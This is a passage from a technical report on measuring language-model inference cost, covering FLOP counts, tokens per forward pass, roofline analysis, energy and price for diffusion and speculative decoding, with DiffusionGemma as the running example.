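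*Reviser* (2026), which compares ways of generating and editing text, counts operations the same way for diffusion models without a cache. It multiplies the number of steps by the FLOP needed in each step to process the full sequence and compute vocabulary scores for every position. For SEDD, an earlier diffusion model, generating 128 positions takes about 515 billion FLOP with 32 steps and 32.9 trillion with 2,048.

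In a model with a cache, "processed length" can mean the number of positions a pass computes or the number they attend to. A DiffusionGemma pass computes 256 positions, each of which may attend to thousands of stored ones. The number of computed positions belongs in the weight term, and the number of attended positions belongs in the attention term. Putting the whole context into the weight term would overstate the compute used in a long conversation many times over.

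Peng and colleagues define compute per token as total decoding FLOP divided by generated tokens, and they give its growth rate for each family. Their rate for block diffusion is the autoregressive rate multiplied by the block size. A schedule would use that much compute if each pass finished only one token, which for DiffusionGemma would mean 256 times the baseline. The real multiple is far lower because a pass finishes many tokens, so growth rates like these can't replace a log.

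The survey also recommends reporting what fraction of positions change from one step to the next. This fraction helps estimate how much computation a better cache could save, but it doesn't lower the operation count, because a position that keeps its token takes as much arithmetic as one that changes, unless the software skips it.

### What belongs in the count

The operation count should include everything the computer did because of the request, and the token count should include only the tokens that remain in the output. The treatment of most borderline cases follows from these two rules.

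| Item | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | Count it on a separate line | It can exceed the cost of the answer and doesn't depend on the answer's length |
| Cached prompt tokens | Leave them out, but record how many there were | The model processed them for an earlier request |
| Cache-append passes | Count them | Each is a pass over a whole finished block |
| Rejected drafts | Count the operations but not the tokens | A wrong guess takes as much arithmetic as a right one |
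| Positions after the end marker | Count the operations if the model ran on them, but not the tokens | The model computed them, but nobody receives them |
| Discarded candidates | Count every branch | A batched pass does the arithmetic for all of them |
| Draft models | Count them with their own parameters and positions | They are usually small, but some run many times |
| Verifiers | Count every position they check | Checking a token takes a full pass through the model for that position |
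| Sampling overhead | Count matrix multiplications and ignore the rest | Only the multiplications are large enough to matter |

Cached prompts are the most debatable case. Leaving them out gives the right total for a server, because the first request's count already includes the operations that later requests skip. But the count for a single request then depends on what other users asked earlier. A comparison of two models or schedules should therefore use a second figure, calculated as if the cache had been empty. Both figures include the stored positions in the attention term, because the model still compares the query at each new position with them.

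"Verifier" can also mean a separate model that scores finished answers, so that the system can return the best of several. That model reads each answer as a prompt, and its cost is 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads. The answers that lose are discarded candidates, and their operations count too. (Whether a legal threshold counts discarded text is a separate question.)

The compute used on positions after the end marker depends on the software. In dInfer, Ma and colleagues stop the diffusion loop once a marker appears, which saves the denoising steps of all later blocks, though the cache refreshes after earlier blocks will already have processed those positions. The rest of the block that contains the marker uses more compute. If an answer ends at the tenth position of a 256-position block, the model still computes the other 246 at every step.

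A published step count can be nearly useless for counting operations when a method discards candidates. Cui and colleagues, whose search method tries four versions of a text in one batched pass, describe the average number of forward passes as a hardware-independent estimate of inference compute. One setting of their method averaged 44.5 steps on MATH-500, which would mean 44.5 evaluations of the sequence if it never searched and 178 if it searched at every step. Finding the actual number between those limits requires a log of the branches.

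### A worked case of speculative decoding

*Vegas* (2026), a paper on speculative decoding with sparse attention, has an example that shows which tokens to count. The drafter proposes "The", "cat" and "sit". The target model accepts the first two and replaces "sit" with "sat". The software discards the target model's prediction for the token after "sit". In the next round, the target model accepts all three drafted tokens and adds a full stop.

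In each round, the target model processes four positions: the last token of the text so far and the three drafted tokens. The first round yields three tokens and the second yields four. Over both rounds, the model processes eight positions to produce seven tokens, which is 1.14 times the autoregressive baseline, plus the drafter's computation.

Longer drafts are less favourable. Suppose the drafter proposes eight tokens, so the target model checks nine positions, and the round produces four tokens:

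9 positions ÷ 4 tokens = 2.25 positions per output token

The target model therefore does 2.25 times the baseline's weight arithmetic. For a model with 3.85 billion active parameters, that is 17.3 billion FLOP per token instead of 7.7 billion. This calculation covers a single hypothetical round and omits the drafter, the prompt and attention.

The four tokens consist of three accepted guesses and one token from the target model. *Resource-Efficient Speculative Decoding for Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) measures progress in tokens committed to the output, not in accepted guesses, and a figure for compute per token should use the same count. Dividing by only the three accepted guesses would give 3.0 instead of 2.25.

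The drafter adds its own cost for each of the eight guesses:

- An n-gram drafter adds nothing.
- A drafter with 5% of the target's active parameters adds 8 × 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.1, for a total of 2.35.
- A draft head that scored every vocabulary entry with Gemma 4's own table would spend nearly 1.5 billion FLOP per guess on that alone. This would add almost 0.4.

Some systems draft far more tokens than they submit for checking. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the drafter keeps working while the target model checks the last draft. It prepares a continuation for each result it anticipates and discards all but one. With a draft length of K and F guesses for each possible stopping point, it drafts K(K + 1)F tokens per round, while an ordinary drafter would draft K. For K = 8 and F = 3, that is 216 tokens instead of 8. If the drafter is 70 times smaller than the target, its compute per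 round grows from the equivalent of about 0.1 target positions to 3.1. If each round yields four tokens, the total compute per token rises from 2.28 to 3.0 times the baseline.

Not all published formulas count the checked positions. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, give the compute for one round as 2(M + γN) FLOP, where M is the size of the target model, N the size of the drafter and γ the draft length. The drafter's term grows with γ, but the target's term is always 2M, the compute for one position. *Efficient LLM Inference over Heterogeneous Edge Networks with Speculative Decoding* (2025) instead multiplies the target's compute per position by 1 + γ in each round and includes attention to the cache.

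For the round above, Bozorgkhoo and Molybog's formula gives the target model a quarter of the baseline's arithmetic per token, while counting every position gives 2.25 times the baseline. Their formula is a reasonable stand-in for time when the processor is mostly waiting for memory, since checking nine positions then takes little longer than computing one. But they wrongly present it as a count of operations, and they rely on it to recommend a drafter about 200 times smaller than the target as the size that gives the most tokens per FLOP.

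In a full count, speculative decoding can't reduce arithmetic. A round that checks γ + 1 positions produces at most γ + 1 tokens, so the target model does at least as much work per token as in baseline decoding, even when every guess is right. A draft length of zero would therefore give the most tokens per FLOP. People use speculative decoding because it reduces the number of passes through the target model.

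### Three definitions of tokens per forward

Tokens per forward (TPF) is often the only efficiency figure in a paper on diffusion decoding. To convert it into operations, the reader has to know which passes were counted. Let F be the number of denoising passes and K the number of blocks. Google DeepMind's denominator for DiffusionGemma is F + K − 1, which includes the passes that append finished blocks to the cache but not the one that reads the prompt. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model but also counts the prompt pass, which gives F + K. The dInfer paper (Ma and colleagues) counts only the diffusion iterations, F.

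An answer of 300 tokens, for example, fills one block of 256 positions and the first 44 of a second. The first block might take 12 denoising steps and the second 8.

| Definition | Passes counted | TPF |
|---|---|---|
| dInfer | 20 denoising | 300 ÷ 20 = 15.0 |
| DiffusionGemma | 20 denoising, 1 append | 300 ÷ 21 = 14.3 |
| *One Block Ahead* | 20 denoising, 1 append, 1 prompt | 300 ÷ 22 = 13.6 |

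The highest figure is 10% above the lowest, although the computer did the same work in all three cases. It processed 21 × 256 = 5,376 positions after the prompt, or about 18 per output token.

The choice matters most for short answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, DiffusionGemma averaged 13.2 passes per answer without reasoning, so counting the prompt pass would increase the total by about 8%. On competitive programming problems with reasoning, it averaged 960 passes, and one more would add about 0.1%. If an answer fits in one block, there is no append pass, and the dInfer and DiffusionGemma definitions agree.

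All three definitions weight passes equally, although passes often process different numbers of positions. *One Block Ahead* counts the prompt as one pass whether it has 100 tokens or 4,000. In dInfer, an ordinary pass with a cache covers about 64 positions, and a full cache refresh covers at least 1,024. One refresh can therefore process as many positions as about 16 ordinary passes, but the dInfer definition doesn't count refreshes.

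The method that Shen and colleagues propose shows that a higher TPF does not always mean less arithmetic. Their decoder refines the next block alongside the current one, so each denoising pass covers 512 positions instead of 256. The next block then starts from a rough draft and needs fewer passes. This raised the average TPF on ten benchmarks by 42%, from 15.64 to 22.25. But a full block now takes about 10.5 double-width passes and one append pass, compared with about 15.4 single-width passes and one append pass before. By this calculation, the model processes about a third more positions for each output token, even though it runs fewer passes.

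Some of that work is always wasted. While the model refines the last block of an answer, it also refines the next block, which the software discards when the answer ends. For an answer that fits in a single block, the discarded block makes up half of the positions in the denoising passes.

Differences in definition don't explain every gap between published TPFs. On HumanEval, Google DeepMind reports a TPF of 23.0 for DiffusionGemma with reasoning, and Shen and colleagues report 18.9 for the same model with its standard decoder. Counting the prompt pass lowers the figure by only about 2%. Averaging explains some of the rest, because dividing Google DeepMind's average number of tokens by its average number of passes gives 21.1, not 23.0. An analyst who has the total numbers of tokens and passes should therefore use them instead of a published TPF.

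### What a DiffusionGemma token costs

Google DeepMind gives an average TPF of 19.74 for DiffusionGemma over seven benchmarks. Each pass covers 256 positions, which leads to a quick estimate:

256 positions per pass ÷ 19.74 tokens per pass ≈ 13 positions per output token

13 positions × 7.7 billion FLOP ≈ 100 billion FLOP per output token

In autoregressive mode, the same weights process one position per token, which takes 7.7 billion FLOP. Diffusion mode needs about 13 times as much arithmetic but one-twentieth as many forward passes. Google DeepMind also states, without giving numbers, that text diffusion needs more FLOP per generated token but far fewer forward passes.

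The TPF formula includes append passes and counts only valid tokens, so the estimate already accounts for those passes and for the unused end of the last block. It omits the prompt, attention and the sampler's arithmetic. It is also based on an average, so the figure for an individual task can be much higher or lower. On IFEval without reasoning, for example, the TPF of 9.0 implies 28 positions per token, or about 220 billion FLOP.

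Most of the sampler's arithmetic comes from self-conditioning, which feeds the predictions of each denoising pass, except the last in a block, into the next pass. This uses the vocabulary table a second time and adds nearly 1.5 billion FLOP per position, or 19% on top of the 7.7 billion. The rest of the sampling, such as calculating entropies and ranking positions, takes a few operations per vocabulary score and adds well under 1%.

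A full count requires a specific request, so this one uses the request from Google DeepMind's speed measurement, with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 1,024 tokens, which fills exactly four blocks. At 12 denoising steps per block, generating the answer takes 51 passes, which process 13,056 positions in total. The table shows the calculated totals for both modes, excluding vocabulary scores the model doesn't need.

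| Trillion FLOP | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer, weights | 99 | 7.9 |
| Writing the answer, attention | 16 | 1.2 |
| Self-conditioning | 17 | 0 |
| Subtotal for the answer | 132 | 9.1 |
| Reading the prompt | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 37 |

Attention hardly changes the ratio between the modes. Every position in a block compares its query with the whole context at every pass, so attention computation grows by about the same factor as the weight arithmetic. Self-conditioning raises the ratio for the answer from 13 to between 14 and 15.

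With the prompt included, the multiple falls to 4.3, because processing the prompt takes the same compute in both modes. It would fall further with a longer prompt and return to more than 14 if the prompt were already in the cache. Both figures can be correct for the same request to the same model, so a report has to state whether its count includes the prompt.

These totals are calculated, not measured, and they assume 12 steps for every block and an answer that ends exactly at the end of a block. They leave out any padding that the processor adds to fill its arithmetic units. They also treat all operations alike, although DiffusionGemma's sampler works at full numerical precision while the rest of the model ran at 8 bits in Google DeepMind's speed tests. The totals compare answers of equal length, but the two modes may generate different numbers of tokens for the same question.

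## Measuring processor time, memory traffic, energy and price

In diffusion mode, DiffusionGemma does about 14 times as many operations per output token as in autoregressive mode, yet it writes a single answer about seven times as fast. When a processor serves one user, fetching data from memory takes far longer than doing the arithmetic. An operation count is therefore a poor guide to processor time, energy or price, each of which has to be measured separately.

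### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do up to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If it runs Gemma 4 26B-A4B with 8-bit weights, each of the 3.85 billion active parameters takes one byte. Generating one token then takes 7.7 billion operations, which the arithmetic units could finish in 4 microseconds. Reading the weights takes at least 1.15 milliseconds, almost 300 times as long.

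The ratio of operations to memory traffic is called arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = FLOP ÷ bytes moved

Every chip has a ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. For the H100 this is 295 FLOP per byte at 16 bits and 591 at 8 bits. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOP per second = the smaller of peak FLOP per second and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

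A program is memory-bound below the ridge point and compute-bound above it. The intensity in the example is 2, so the GPU can use at most 2/591 of its peak, or about 0.3%. Singh gets the same limit for 16-bit weights, where the intensity is 1 and the ridge point is 295, and notes that better software can't raise that limit for a single request.

Computing more positions in each pass raises arithmetic intensity, because the processor reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 16-bit weights and a short context, a dense model's intensity in operations per byte equals the number of positions in the pass, whether they belong to one request or to many. An H100 therefore reaches its ridge point with about 295 autoregressive requests, nine or ten requests that each process a block of 32 positions, or two that each process a block of 256. Schedules that work on blocks use up the processor's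 spare arithmetic capacity at much smaller batch sizes.

In a mixture-of-experts model, extra positions also bring in extra weights, because different positions use different experts. If each of n positions picks k of E experts at random, *The economics of speculative decoding* gives the expected number of different experts per layer as:

E · (1 − (1 − k/E)^n)

According to the formula, a DiffusionGemma pass uses nearly all 128 experts, but Google DeepMind measured an average of 84 on PG-19, a collection of books. Positions in the same passage evidently tend to choose the same experts, so the formula overstates the memory traffic for a block of text.

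The parameter counts give a rough estimate of the traffic in bytes. DiffusionGemma's total exceeds its active parameters by 21.35 billion, which belong to the 120 experts that a position doesn't use, so each expert has about 0.18 billion parameters across all layers. Reading 84 experts instead of 8 raises the weights read per pass from 3.85 to about 17 gigabytes at 8 bits. Reading those weights takes at least 5.2 milliseconds, while the weight arithmetic for 256 positions takes at least 1 millisecond. By this estimate, DiffusionGemma is still memory-bound when it serves one request. An O'Reilly article on the economics of text diffusion describes diffusion as compute-bound even at a batch size of one, which may be true of dense models with long blocks but doesn't seem true here.

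Long contexts add memory traffic that batching can't reduce, because the requests in a batch share the weights but each has its own KV cache. For Llama-3-70B, Singh calculates that attention to the cache performs 8 FLOP per byte at any batch size. Cache traffic exceeds weight traffic when the context per request is above 427,000 tokens for a single request, 13,400 for a batch of 32, and 1,700 for a batch of 256.

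Singh concludes that generation is memory-bound in practically every setting that matters. This depends on the form of attention, though. *The economics of speculative decoding* analyses the compressed attention that DeepSeek developed, which stores much less per token. At 16,384 tokens of context, its intensity is 240 for one new position and 476 for two, and the ridge point of Nvidia's newer B200 is 281. With this attention, checking even one drafted token uses up the spare arithmetic. (Both analyses calculate these limits from specifications, and neither measures them.)

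### Three kinds of model on one GPU

Peng and colleagues measured how these limits affect speed. They ran three models of similar size on one Nvidia A800 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama-3.1-8B is autoregressive, LLaDA-8B uses full-sequence diffusion without a cache, and Fast-dLLM v2-7B uses block diffusion with a cache. All three used the same software library and 16-bit precision. The prompts were GSM8K problems, about 40 tokens long on their own and about 920 with five worked examples added. They varied the output length from 64 to 2,048 tokens and the batch size from 1 to 64.

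With default settings, both diffusion models finished about one token per pass. Llama was the fastest, followed by block diffusion, then LLaDA. The longer prompt reduced LLaDA's throughput by about 75% for 64-token outputs and about 50% for 1,024-token outputs, while the other two models lost only around 10%. Larger batches didn't help LLaDA because computing over the whole sequence at every pass already used all the GPU's arithmetic capacity.

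The researchers then let the block diffusion model commit every token whose probability passed a threshold. At a batch size of one, its throughput rose by a factor of up to 3.1, from 46 to 142 tokens per second, and it overtook Llama at every output length. It stayed ahead up to a batch size of 2 with the long prompt and 4 with the short one, but fell behind at larger sizes.

Peng and colleagues explain such reversals with an identity:

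tokens per second = FLOP per second ÷ FLOP per token

A block decoder needs fewer FLOP per token when it commits more tokens per pass. Batching raises the FLOP per second until the processor reaches its peak. After that, throughput depends only on the FLOP per token, which is lowest for autoregressive decoding. A block decoder starts closer to the peak than an autoregressive one, so it gains less from each request added to the batch.

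In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on an Nvidia A100. With 128-token prompts, the throughput of Llama-3-8B kept rising up to a batch size of 16, while a block version of LLaDA levelled off at around 8. But they used one denoising step per output token, so their result doesn't apply to decoders that finish many tokens per pass.

The figure of 142 tokens per second also needs caution. To get outputs of equal length, Peng and colleagues made the autoregressive and block diffusion models continue after the end-of-text marker. DiffusionGemma's answers to GSM8K problems average about 300 tokens without reasoning, so in a 2,048-token output most of the text probably comes after the real answer. If that text is repetitive, a confidence threshold will accept it unusually fast, which may partly explain why the speed-up grew with output length.

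### DiffusionGemma's speed for one user and for many

Google DeepMind measured a much larger advantage for diffusion in 2026. It ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B-A4B on one H100 at 8-bit precision, with a single request of 4,096 prompt tokens and 1,024 output tokens. A diffusion pass over 256 positions took only 3.2 times as much GPU time as an autoregressive pass over one position.

Some parts of the pass slowed down more than others. The expert layers took 4.3 times as long, less than half of the 10.5-fold increase in the number of experts, so a count of bytes doesn't predict the time exactly either. Attention took 4 times as long. Sampling time rose from 0.56 to 3.06 milliseconds, mainly because of self-conditioning. The other operations took at most twice as long.

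The speed-up over autoregressive decoding is the number of tokens per forward pass (TPF) divided by r, the ratio of the two pass times:

speed-up = TPF ÷ r

Google DeepMind's average TPF is 19.74. With r = 3.2, the speed-up comes to 6.2, but the reported speeds of 1,456 and 204 tokens per second differ by a factor of 7.1. The results differ because 3.2 compares only GPU time. Work on the server's main processor, such as turning tokens back into text, adds about 1 millisecond to every pass in both modes, which is a larger share of the shorter autoregressive pass. End-to-end, a diffusion pass takes 13.56 milliseconds and an autoregressive pass takes 4.90 milliseconds (1/204 of a second), so the ratio is 2.77 and the speed-up is 19.74 ÷ 2.77, or 7.1.

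The table combines these timings with the operation counts for the same request, excluding the prompt. The last three rows are calculated.

| One request on an H100 | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time per pass | 3.9 ms | 12.63 ms | 3.2 |
| End-to-end time per pass | 4.90 ms | 13.56 ms | 2.8 |
| Output tokens per pass | 1 | 19.74 | 19.7 |
| Output tokens per second | 204 | 1,456 | 7.1 |
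| Operations per output token | 8.9 billion | 129 billion | 14.5 |
| Operations per second | 1.8 trillion | 188 trillion | 103 |
| Share of the GPU's 8-bit peak | 0.09% | 9.5% | 103 |

The identity from Peng and colleagues explains the whole speedup. Diffusion mode needs 14.5 times as many operations per token but performs 103 times as many per second, so it generates tokens 7.1 times as fast (103 ÷ 14.5). It still leaves about 90% of the GPU's peak arithmetic throughput unused.

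The 1,456 figure combines two workloads, because the TPF is averaged over seven benchmarks and the pass time comes from the test with a 4,096-token prompt. Speeds on individual benchmarks range from 732 tokens per second on IFEval without reasoning, where many answers fill only part of a block, to 1,981 on HumanEval without reasoning. Dividing TPF by speed gives the time per pass, which is 12.3 milliseconds on HumanEval without reasoning and 15.9 on Codeforces with reasoning. The Codeforces answers average more than 11,000 tokens, so attention over a longer context probably makes the passes slower.

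A fairer baseline is Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, which reached 303 tokens per second and reduces diffusion's speed advantage to a factor of 4.8. Google DeepMind gives this baseline a TPF of 1.40, but its speed is 1.49 times the 204 tokens per second reached without speculative decoding. By the formula, both figures can be right only if a pass that drafts and checks tokens is faster than a plain pass. More likely, the two speeds come from different workloads, so the factor of 4.8 is approximate.

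Diffusion's advantage shrinks as more users share the GPU. In Google DeepMind's test, autoregressive decoding overtook diffusion in total throughput at around 32 concurrent requests. Peng and colleagues saw this reversal at much smaller batch sizes of 2 to 4. DiffusionGemma finishes about 20 tokens per pass, while the block diffusion model gained only a factor of about 3 from committing several tokens at once. DiffusionGemma also has sparse expert layers, which leave more arithmetic idle at small batch sizes, and it ran on specialised serving software instead of a general-purpose library.

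The crossover at 32 can shift with the software and the workload. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned the software for larger batches and expects significant gains from a more efficient sampling step. Longer contexts may also favour diffusion, because it reads the KV cache once per pass, which is about a twentieth as often per token as autoregressive decoding. If both modes became fully compute-bound, autoregressive decoding would be faster by roughly the ratio of their operation counts. Any claim that one schedule is faster therefore has to include the number of concurrent requests and the context length.

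### Adding memory traffic to the operation count

A single number can combine arithmetic and memory traffic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, propose "equivalent FLOPs", or eFLOPs:

eFLOPs = FLOP + I × bytes moved

The total adds the job's arithmetic operations to the bytes it moves, counting each byte as I operations. I is the chip's ridge point, the number of operations the processor could do in the time it takes to move one byte. Dividing the total by the chip's peak speed gives the time the job would take if arithmetic and memory transfers never overlapped.

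The researchers assume large batches, where many requests share each read of the weights, so they leave weight traffic out and count only the KV cache. For one answer with a prompt of L_in tokens and an output of L_out tokens, the formula is:

eFLOPs = 2 · P · L_out + (r_g + I) · D · (2 · L_in · L_out + L_out²)

P is the number of active parameters, D is the size of the cache per token, and r_g is the number of query heads that share each stored key and value. The last term grows with the square of the output length, so it adds disproportionately to the total for long chains of reasoning. It also adds disproportionately for small models, because their caches are large relative to their weights. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of the model, while the far larger Qwen3-32B needs only 8 gigabytes.

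Counting cache traffic as well as operations changes which model looks most efficient. By operations alone, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model is equivalent to generating about 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one. When cache traffic dominates, the equivalent is only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 models of every size were the best choice over a substantial range of budgets when only operations were counted. Under eFLOPs, which count both, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones even at accuracies below 40%.

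Sadhukhan and colleagues checked whether this depends on adding arithmetic and memory traffic together. Processors can do arithmetic and fetch data at the same time, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the larger of the two. The ranking hardly changed, except that larger models did slightly better. The assumption about batch size matters more. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to a model on a local machine with little memory, where reading the weights can dominate.

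In general, eFLOPs reverse a ranking when the option with fewer operations moves more bytes, and I times the extra bytes exceeds the operations saved. The two modes of DiffusionGemma are a good test of this, and the table gives estimates for them in billions per output token. The estimates use the weight traffic calculated above and a cache of 0.28 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens.

| What the estimate counts | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Lower |
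|---|---|---|---|
| Operations only, 4,096-token prompt | 8.9 | 129 | Autoregressive |
| Operations and weight reads, one request, same prompt | 2,280 | 640 | Diffusion |
| Operations and cache reads, large batch, 32,000-token context | 180 | 200 | Almost equal |
| The same, with the 16-bit ridge point | 96 | 195 | Autoregressive |

For a single request, including memory traffic in the formula reverses the ranking and correctly makes diffusion the faster mode. The predicted speed-up is only 3.6, about half of the measured 7.1, because the formula uses the H100's full memory bandwidth for both modes. The autoregressive pass read weights at about 29% of that bandwidth and the diffusion pass at about 41%.

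In the large-batch case, the result depends on which ridge point the analyst chooses. The third row uses 591, for 8-bit arithmetic. If attention runs at 16 bits, 295 may be more appropriate, and autoregressive decoding then has a much lower eFLOP count. A report that gives an eFLOP figure should therefore state the chip, the precision and the types of memory traffic included. Reporting operations and bytes separately is safer, since readers can then apply their own hardware's ridge point.

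### Energy per token and per answer

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a faster schedule saves energy unless it raises power by a larger factor. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) tested this for speculative decoding on an Apple computer, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as the target model and no KV cache. Without drafting, generating 100 tokens took between 1,005 and 1,326 joules. On legal text, a drafter that looks up continuations in a store of legal documents reduced the energy from 1,326 to 529 joules. Mean power stayed between 16 and 31 watts in all 63 configurations, so the energy savings closely matched the speed-ups. The paper limits this finding to decoding without a cache.

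On data-centre GPUs, speculative decoding can also waste energy. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* reports energy measurements on H100 and H200 GPUs, using batch sizes of up to 64 and text from five corpora. For dense models, checking the drafts used more energy than writing them. At large batch sizes, checking the long drafts from block drafters became compute-bound, and using these drafters increased energy use instead of reducing it. Without drafting, increasing the batch size also lowered the energy per token.

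For a single request to DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode would use more energy than autoregressive mode only if the GPU drew more than 7.1 times as much power. This is unlikely, because reading weights already keeps the memory busy in autoregressive mode. Autoregressive decoding probably uses less energy for large batches, where it is faster and does less arithmetic.

The usual way to measure GPU energy is to read a counter built into the hardware. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) describes the procedure for Nvidia chips:

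1. Read the GPU's cumulative energy counter, in millijoules, just before generation starts.
2. Generate at least 200 tokens, which takes about two seconds, so that the counter updates several times.
3. Read the counter again after the last token and take the difference.
4. Repeat the run ten times and report the mean, checking the spread to see whether the measurement is stable.

This figure covers the GPU's energy while it generates the answer. It leaves out the energy used to read the prompt, run the server's other components and cool the hardware. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers single GPUs and clusters and can break energy down by component, warns that results depend heavily on the instruments and the tester's level of access to the hardware. Anyone reporting an energy figure therefore has to state which components and phases it includes.

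Energy per output token can fall while total energy rises. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 with a batch of 16 requests and 4,000 tokens of context. When they increased the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the energy used to read the prompt was divided among more tokens. The energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

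The benefit of batching also depends on prompt length. For 10-token outputs, increasing the batch from one request to 16 reduced the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with 512 tokens of context but only 1.17 with 4,000. This is probably because a job with the longer context consists mostly of processing the prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy even for a single request.

Tasks differ more in energy per answer than in energy per token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared many models on B200 GPUs, using the most energy-efficient configuration for each. Answers to problem-solving tasks averaged 4,625 joules, 25 times as much as answers in ordinary conversation. The problem-solving answers had about ten times as many tokens. Each token also took more energy, because the longer outputs filled the memory and left room for fewer requests at once.

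Current energy benchmarks measure different things. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the AI Energy Score reports energy per query at a batch size of one, where each token can take much more energy than on a busy server. MLPerf Power measures the efficiency of a whole system that must reach a required accuracy. Token Arena reports joules per correct answer, but estimates them from assumptions about hardware power. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a ranking at a batch size of one may not apply to a commercial service. This matters especially for block diffusion, which is best suited to handling one request at a time.

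### Price per token

The O'Reilly article reduces the cost of running a model to one formula:

cost per token = cost of the machine per hour ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the share of the machine's capacity that users need, not the share of peak arithmetic in the DiffusionGemma table. A GPU can be busy all day and still use less than 1% of its peak arithmetic.

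The article gives a price of about $55 an hour for an Amazon server with eight H100s, or about $33 with a one-year commitment. At the lower rate, one GPU costs roughly $4.13 an hour. If that GPU ran DiffusionGemma continuously for one user at a time, a million output tokens would cost about $0.79 in diffusion mode and $5.62 in autoregressive mode, not counting the prompt. Diffusion mode would be cheaper even though it would take more than 14 times as many operations. At 10% utilisation, both costs would be ten times as high, but the operations per token would not change.

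Batch size has an even larger effect. The article estimates it can change the cost per token 10- to 30-fold on the same hardware, although its throughput figures are rough and apply to models of about 70 billion parameters. List prices also reflect the provider's profit margin and what customers will pay. The article's examples range from 40 cents per million tokens for a small model to between $5 and $15 for advanced ones, and the prices don't show how much of that difference is compute.

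At best, a price sets a loose upper limit on compute. If a provider pays $4.13 per GPU-hour and doesn't sell below cost, $0.40 per million tokens covers at most 349 seconds on an H100, enough for 6.9 × 10^17 operations at the GPU's 8-bit peak. That is 690 billion operations per token, about 90 times what Gemma 4 26B-A4B needs in autoregressive mode. The true figure could be anywhere below this limit, and the limit itself is too low if the provider pays less for hardware or sells at a loss.

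The speed of a commercial service is similarly weak evidence of how much compute it uses. Google DeepMind measured Mercury 2, a closed diffusion model, at 600 tokens per second through the model's public interface. An outsider can't convert that speed into operations without knowing the hardware, batch size and number of parameters.

### Which unit answers which question

| Question | Unit | What to report with it |
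|---|---|---|
| How much arithmetic did the answer take? | FLOP per answer | Active parameters, positions processed, whether the prompt counts |
| How long did the user wait? | Seconds, end-to-end | Hardware, concurrent requests, prompt and output length |
| How much text can a server produce? | Total output tokens per second | Concurrent requests, context length, numerical precision, serving software |
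| How much hardware time did the answer take? | GPU-seconds per answer | GPU model, batch size, how requests in a batch share the time |
| How much of the processor's arithmetic did the job use? | Percentage of peak FLOP per second | Precision of the peak figure, whether rejected or discarded work counts |
| Is memory or arithmetic the bottleneck? | FLOP per byte, compared with the ridge point | Batch size, context length, precision, experts read per pass |
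| Which design needs less of both? | FLOP and bytes, or eFLOPs | Chip, ridge point, whether weight reads count |
| How much electricity did the answer take? | Joules per answer | Components and phases measured, batch size |
| What did the buyer pay? | Price per answer | Date, input and output prices, discounts |

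## Summarising a cost that varies from one answer to the next

With a fixed schedule, one measurement of compute per token holds for every answer of similar length. With speculative decoding or adaptive stopping, one answer may take several times as much compute as the next. Anyone reporting compute for thousands of answers therefore has to choose an average, a denominator and a way to describe the spread. In DiffusionGemma's published results, the choice of average alone can change the compute per token by a third or more.

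### What to report besides the mean

Suppose a DiffusionGemma service receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are like the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 100 are like the programming problems from Codeforces. With reasoning on, Google DeepMind reports an average of 43.4 forward passes per answer for GSM8K and 959.6 for Codeforces. If every answer took exactly the average for its type, the summary would look like this:

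| Figure | Forward passes | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 43 | The cost of a typical answer |
| Mean | 135 | Budgets, since the mean times the number of answers gives the total |
| 95th percentile | 960 | The longest waits, and the capacity to handle them |
| Total | 135,020 | The compute actually used |

Multiplying the median by 1,000 would give less than a third of the true total, because the 100 programming answers account for 71% of the passes. The mean gives the right total, but no single answer used that number of passes.

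Real answers within the same task also vary in how many passes they take. Liang and colleagues plotted the number of passes per answer for their adaptive decoder. On GSM8K the counts form a narrow peak around the mean of 76.3, so the mean describes most answers well. On MATH-500 they spread widely around a mean of 148.3, with a long tail of answers that take many passes, so a report needs to include the upper percentiles.

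The summary should also state any cap and how often answers reached it. DiffusionGemma has a cap of 48 denoising steps per block, and a server usually also limits the number of tokens per answer. A cap cuts off the tail of the distribution, so if 10% of answers reach it, the 95th percentile equals the cap and the mean is lower than it would be without the cap.

A token limit is a poor estimate of how many tokens answers use. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 increased average use by only 2.9 tokens, because nearly all answers already finished within the lower limit. In another test the limit was too low, and raising it from 256 to 1,024 improved 197 of 512 answers. The share of answers that hit the limit would have distinguished the two cases.

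### Effective denoising steps

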